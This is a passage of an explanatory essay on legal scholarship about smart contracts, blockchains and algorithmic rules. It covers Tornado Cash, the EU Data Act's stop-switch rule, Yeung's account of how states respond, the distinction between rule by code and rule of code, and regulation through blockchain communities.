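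The developers fared worse. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could seek a second trial on those charges.

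"Unstoppable" is therefore a fair description of the Tornado Cash contracts, but not of the people and services around them. Authorities could still make the system riskier and less convenient to use, and they could punish developers, though punishing them did not stop the program or return anyone's money.

### A legal duty to include a switch

Legislators can instead require programmers to build in a way of stopping a program before they release it. Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, a 2023 regulation on access to data, does this for smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. Such a contract must have internal functions that can reset, stop or interrupt it, as well as a mechanism for ending its transactions. The duty falls on the vendor of the application or, if there is no vendor, on whoever deploys smart contracts for others as a business.

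The rule would not have helped with The DAO or Tornado Cash, because neither carried out a data-sharing agreement. Even if it had covered the aunt's contract, it might not have helped her. Under the regulation's preamble, stopping a contract implies the consent of both parties, and her nephew would have been very unlikely to agree.

Somebody also has to control the switch. A court can address its orders to that person, but a thief can bribe or hack them, and the other users have to trust them. A programmer can divide the control, for example by requiring three out of five people to approve a stop, but users still have to trust the group.

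Article 36 began to apply on 12 September 2025. Two months later, the European Commission proposed deleting it as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The deletion requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

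## How have other scholars and the authors themselves responded?

The slogan "law is code" has changed meaning as people, including its authors, have reused it. De Filippi and Hassan first used it for legal rules and contracts written as software. In 2024 De Filippi and colleagues called it a "blockchain-specific" idea and also used "law as code" as one of several names for the rules inside a blockchain network. Such rules can exist without any law or contract for the code to replace.

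An essay in *Recht Jurisprudenz Wissenschaft* (2025), a volume for that year's congress of Swiss lawyers, has a section headed "From 'Code is Law' to 'Law is Code'" under "Historical Developments". This placement suggests that the phrase now names a period as well as a thesis. Acorroni (2025), in *From codex to code*, also pairs "code as law" with "law as code", but takes the pairing from a 2021 work by Emmie Nordell.

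Acorroni thinks it is a mistake to ask whether law or software will win, because the two overlap and can support each other. Following Hildebrandt, Acorroni distinguishes technology that enforces a rule from technology that only prompts people to follow it. A car that detects a tired driver could stop, or it could sound a warning and leave the decision to the driver. De Filippi and Hassan's contrast between preventing a breach and punishing it later fits the car that stops but hardly covers the warning, though much software influences people in that way.

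Acorroni also answers the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 was more interested in how people use code to avoid the law. Wu thought this most valuable to individuals and large, disorganized groups with little influence over legislators, and his main example was file sharing. Acorroni replies that Wu neglects the everyday ways code regulates people, and blames the file-sharing conflict partly on copyright law's failure to adapt. The two positions are compatible, since Wu explains why somebody might write a program to avoid the law, while Acorroni is more concerned with how it affects its users.

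### Will states stand aside?

In *Regulation by Blockchain* (2019), the legal scholar Karen Yeung looks at the same question from the government's side and gives a rival answer. She is not replying to the 2016 article, which she does not cite, though she cites other work by De Filippi.

Yeung thinks people who expect blockchains to escape the law rely on two implausible assumptions. The first is that a blockchain protects its users at least as well as the law does, and the second is that states will leave it alone because they have no reason or no means to intervene. A blockchain can make a payment secure, but it can't protect the payer from a dangerous product or an exploitative seller. Citizens expect the state to provide that protection, and she thinks officials will try to, even on a network that nobody runs.

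How officials respond should depend mainly on why people use the blockchain. Yeung calls the first motive hostile evasion, the wish to escape legal requirements. She expects a game of cat and mouse, in which officials chase whichever intermediaries they can reach. American authorities closed Silk Road, an online market where people bought illegal goods with bitcoin, but didn't try to restrict Bitcoin itself. In 2015 Ripple Labs, which ran a virtual currency exchange, agreed to a $700,000 penalty over alleged breaches of money-laundering rules.

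Yeung doubted that regulating through exchanges would keep working if users no longer needed them. Officials might then turn to developers and miners, but she left open whether that would succeed. Courts have since convicted developers in the Tornado Cash cases while the program kept running, which partly answers the question.

In efficient alignment, people use the technology to comply with the law more cheaply. Yeung's example is Corda, a shared ledger that a group of large banks set up for financial agreements. The parties can attach their written contract to the record, and if the program and the contract conflict, the contract prevails. She compares this to a patriarchal marriage, because one partner has agreed in advance to defer. In De Filippi and Hassan's scheme, Corda would belong to the third phase, since the code can be checked against the written contract.

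The remaining motive is to reduce transactional friction. These users don't particularly object to the law's content, but they want to avoid its delays, paperwork and cost. In a pilot project in Brooklyn, neighbours with solar panels sold spare electricity to one another through Ethereum. A smart contract in such a scheme could cut off a customer who missed a payment, whereas energy regulators have rules to protect vulnerable customers. Yeung predicts "uneasy coexistence" while such a scheme stays small. She expects officials to tolerate a few neighbours trading power if they meet basic safety requirements, and to step in if the scheme grows to supply the public.

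She finds this case the hardest to judge, because a liberal state should usually let informed adults take risks together. But she argues that the risks seldom fall only on the people who agreed to them. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Philipp Paech, in which a company becomes insolvent and a smart contract automatically moves assets out of its estate. Insolvency law would have made the ordinary creditors share those assets equally, and the creditors who lose out never agreed to the program. This is a stronger argument for intervention than the complaint that nobody voted on the code, because it holds even if everyone who signed up is content.

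Sorting cases by motive is difficult because the same program can serve all three motives. Using De Filippi and Hassan's imagined copyright system to collect a levy that the law already imposes would be efficient alignment, and using it to sell remix licenses without lawyers would alleviate friction. A musician who used it to hide royalties from the tax office would be evading the law. A government therefore can't tell from the code which response is appropriate. Yeung recognizes that users of one network have mixed motives, and she presents her scheme as a hypothesis about how states will behave.

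Sarah Green, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, agreed with its main conclusion. She thought it naive to suppose that anyone could opt out of a state's jurisdiction on their own. De Filippi and Hassan had not supposed this, since they accepted that courts could still act wherever a smart contract involved the outside world. They differ from Yeung in fearing that code would displace the law's protections, which she expects governments to fight to keep.

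### The people behind the barrier

In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) answer a more drastic claim than De Filippi and Hassan's. They respond to the legal theorists Hildebrandt, Roger Brownsword and William Lucy, who has written of the "death of law". One point in dispute is whether a rule that nobody can break is still a rule.

Brownsword gives the example of a golf cart that uses satellite positioning and cannot leave its permitted path. A "keep off the grass" sign is an instruction that a player may disobey, but the cart's limits involve no instruction for her to follow or disobey. Brownsword concludes that such technology doesn't guide people by norms at all, since it only determines what is possible.

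Ződi and Bódig agree that the player no longer has a choice, but point out that other people do. Somebody designed the cart, somebody bought it, and a regulator may have told them what the cart must do. Each of them can obey or disobey the rules that apply to their own work. On this account, technology shifts legal regulation from the many people the technology constrains to the few who control it.

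That makes the accountability problem look more manageable, at least for DRM, where a publisher chose the restrictions and a legislature can regulate the publisher. It helps less with a smart contract whose developers have given up control. Ződi and Bódig themselves say their account would fail if nobody was responsible for what the technology did to people.

Ződi and Bódig offer another explanation for the precise drafting that De Filippi and Hassan thought they had noticed. Since the nineteenth century, states have done more and more to prevent harm, in areas from factory safety to consumer protection. Much of the resulting law sets out step by step what people must do, such as which kind of fire alarm to install, and leaves courts little to interpret. Ződi and Bódig say such rules spread widely in the 1960s and 1970s.

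Detailed duties are easy to turn into checklists, and then into software. At first the software helps people comply. A regulator may later make it compulsory, and once it can block every breach, no one needs to tell the user what the duty is. This process also ends with a rule that exists for its users only in code, but it begins with the growth of the regulatory state. So even if a study found that statutes had become more precise, that alone would not show that software was the cause.

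### Rules that learn

In 2017, Hassan and De Filippi published *The Expansion of Algorithmic Governance*, a three-page paper with the same subtitle as the original article. It extends their thesis to machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, and gives more attention to governments. Its examples include the American No Fly List, which relied on data mining to predict security threats, and programs that help judges decide on sentences and parole.

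They mainly argued that machine learning could make coded rules flexible. Suppose a program refuses parole to anyone with two convictions for violence. It would refuse an eighty-year-old man who can barely walk, because the programmer didn't think of such a case. A system trained on the records of thousands of released prisoners might detect that the risk falls sharply with age and give him a lower score, without anyone having to write the exception. This partly answers the objection that code is too rigid.

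A learned system is harder to hold to account, though. Under the fixed rule, a prisoner knows why he was refused, so he can show that one of the convictions belongs to somebody else or argue that the rule is unfair. The learned system gives him a score that may combine dozens of factors, and if its operator retrains it before his appeal, he may be arguing about a rule that no longer applies. The records it learns from can also be skewed. If the police made more arrests in some neighbourhoods, the system may learn to treat everyone from those places as dangerous. Hassan and De Filippi warned of biased results, rules that people struggle to understand or question, and rules that differ from one person to the next.

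The gain in flexibility is also smaller than it first appears. A system trained on past cases learns their patterns and may misjudge a case unlike any of them. Language models handle unfamiliar cases better and can write out reasons, but even a plausible reason may not show how the model reached its decision.

Hassan and De Filippi feared that rules tailored to individuals might destroy the principle that everyone is equal before the law. Tailoring alone doesn't do this: income tax takes different amounts from different people, and most regard that as equal treatment because the same published scale applies to all. Ződi and Bódig describe ordinary legislation that comes close to naming its subjects. When they wrote, the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, in practice covered 22 services belonging to six companies. Those companies at least know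 the rules and can dispute them. The danger with a rule learned from data is that someone treated differently may be unable to find out whether the difference was justified.

The 2017 paper discusses blockchains and machine learning separately and doesn't explain how they would work together. The two conflict, since a blockchain keeps a rule fixed and machine learning keeps revising it. The most likely combination is a smart contract that uses a learning system as its oracle, which would make the judgment flexible but not its execution.

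### Who stands above the code?

By 2024 De Filippi had turned, with Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers, to the question of whether anyone has authority over the code. They observed that most writing on the subject compared the built-in properties of law and code, such as natural versus formal language, or enforcement after a breach versus before it. They listed the 2016 distinction among these earlier accounts.

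De Filippi and colleagues based their answer on a distinction from political theory. Under the rule of law, the government must obey the law too, while under rule by law, a ruler uses the law to control others without being subject to it. They see the same contrast in software. A social network is an example of rule by code, because the company writes the program, can change it overnight, and can remove a user by altering a setting. A public blockchain is meant to follow the rule of code, in which the program binds everyone, including its authors. For example, a Bitcoin miner who awards himself extra coins gains nothing, because the other computers will reject his block.

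The later distinction between rule by code and rule of code is clearer than the one in the 2016 article, where De Filippi and Hassan conceded that a smart contract differed from DRM more in concept than in technology. The practical test is now whether somebody can change the program at will. For example, a publisher that controls a music player rules by code. If the publisher also sells song tokens on a public blockchain and keeps no power to alter them, the tokens fall under the rule of code, even though the player that checks them does not.

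De Filippi and colleagues think the rule of code could meet many formal requirements of the rule of law. The rules are public and fairly stable, bind everyone, and apply only to future actions. But these qualities don't make a rule fair, and a program can apply a terrible rule consistently. For an opposing view on the formal requirements, they cite Jan Oster's 2021 article *Code Is Code and Law Is Law*, whose title rejects both "code is law" and "law is code".

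They also admit that many of these systems are far less decentralized than their supporters say. A few large mining pools control most of Bitcoin's computing power. Control is similarly concentrated in many blockchains that choose validators by how much currency they have put up, and in DAOs that a few token holders or key holders dominate.

De Filippi and colleagues reply that even powerful participants must follow the code and can change it only by the procedure in the code. This is convincing for a miner, who can't force a new rule on the rest of the network, but much less so for three people who hold the upgrade keys to a DAO. A king whose constitution lets him rewrite any law by decree also follows the procedure, and nobody would call that the rule of law. Systems of this kind look more like rule by code with several rulers, so the new distinction probably excludes many projects that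 people describe as decentralized.

### Regulating through the community

De Filippi and colleagues also disagree with scholars who think state law should always prevail. They regard a blockchain's rules as their own legal order that can exist alongside state law, somewhat like the internal rules of a multinational company. They accept that governments may need to influence these systems, and they compare two ways of doing it.

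The first is to put legal duties on whoever is within reach, the method that worked on the internet. They call this regulation by code. A government can license exchanges, ban mining, as Iran did to prevent blackouts, or hold developers responsible for what their software does. In an English case, the company Tulip Trading argued that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to help it recover stolen coins. The High Court rejected the idea. The Court of Appeal was more sympathetic and sent the case to trial, but Tulip Trading dropped it in April 2024 before the trial took place.

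Targeting ordinary users can produce absurd results. After the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, anonymous users used it to send small sums to famous people, including the television host Jimmy Fallon. Nobody can refuse a payment on Ethereum, so the recipients had arguably dealt with a sanctioned service without doing anything.

De Filippi and colleagues' larger objection is that this method works only where a few people have control, and gives governments a reason to encourage such concentration. Blockchains could then end up like the internet, with a handful of regulated companies in charge. They cite a report from September 2022 that at least 23 percent of Ethereum's blocks were complying with American sanctions. Some validators were apparently excluding transactions as a precaution, even where the sanctions did not apply to them.

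They prefer what they call regulation via governance. A blockchain's community decides whether to change its software, and each member's choice depends partly on what they expect the others to do, since a version that few people use is worth little. Economists call the option that people expect each other to choose a Schelling point. Developers, exchanges and well-known figures help establish it. A government can't edit the code, but it can use penalties and rewards to change what these people consider acceptable, and the code may change as a result.

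Their main evidence is a 2017 accident in which a flaw in software from the company Parity froze more than $150 million worth of ether in its users' digital wallets. Ethereum's users had rescued the investors in The DAO the year before, and some now asked for another rescue. The community decided against it, partly because of a belief that the record should stay as it was, but also because several developers feared legal liability. Yoichi Hirai, who edited proposals for changes to Ethereum, resigned because he was concerned that a standard procedure for recovering lost funds might break Japanese law.

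The Parity case shows that law can influence a network that no government controls. It is weaker support for regulation via governance as a policy, because no government planned the outcome and the people whose money was frozen did not get it back. The pressure also came from developers' fear of being sued, and De Filippi and colleagues count developer liability as a form of regulation by code, so the two approaches may be hard to tell apart in practice. De Filippi and colleagues leave it to later work to decide which mix of code, incentives, community norms and law would keep a blockchain decentralized and also make it legitimate to people outside it.
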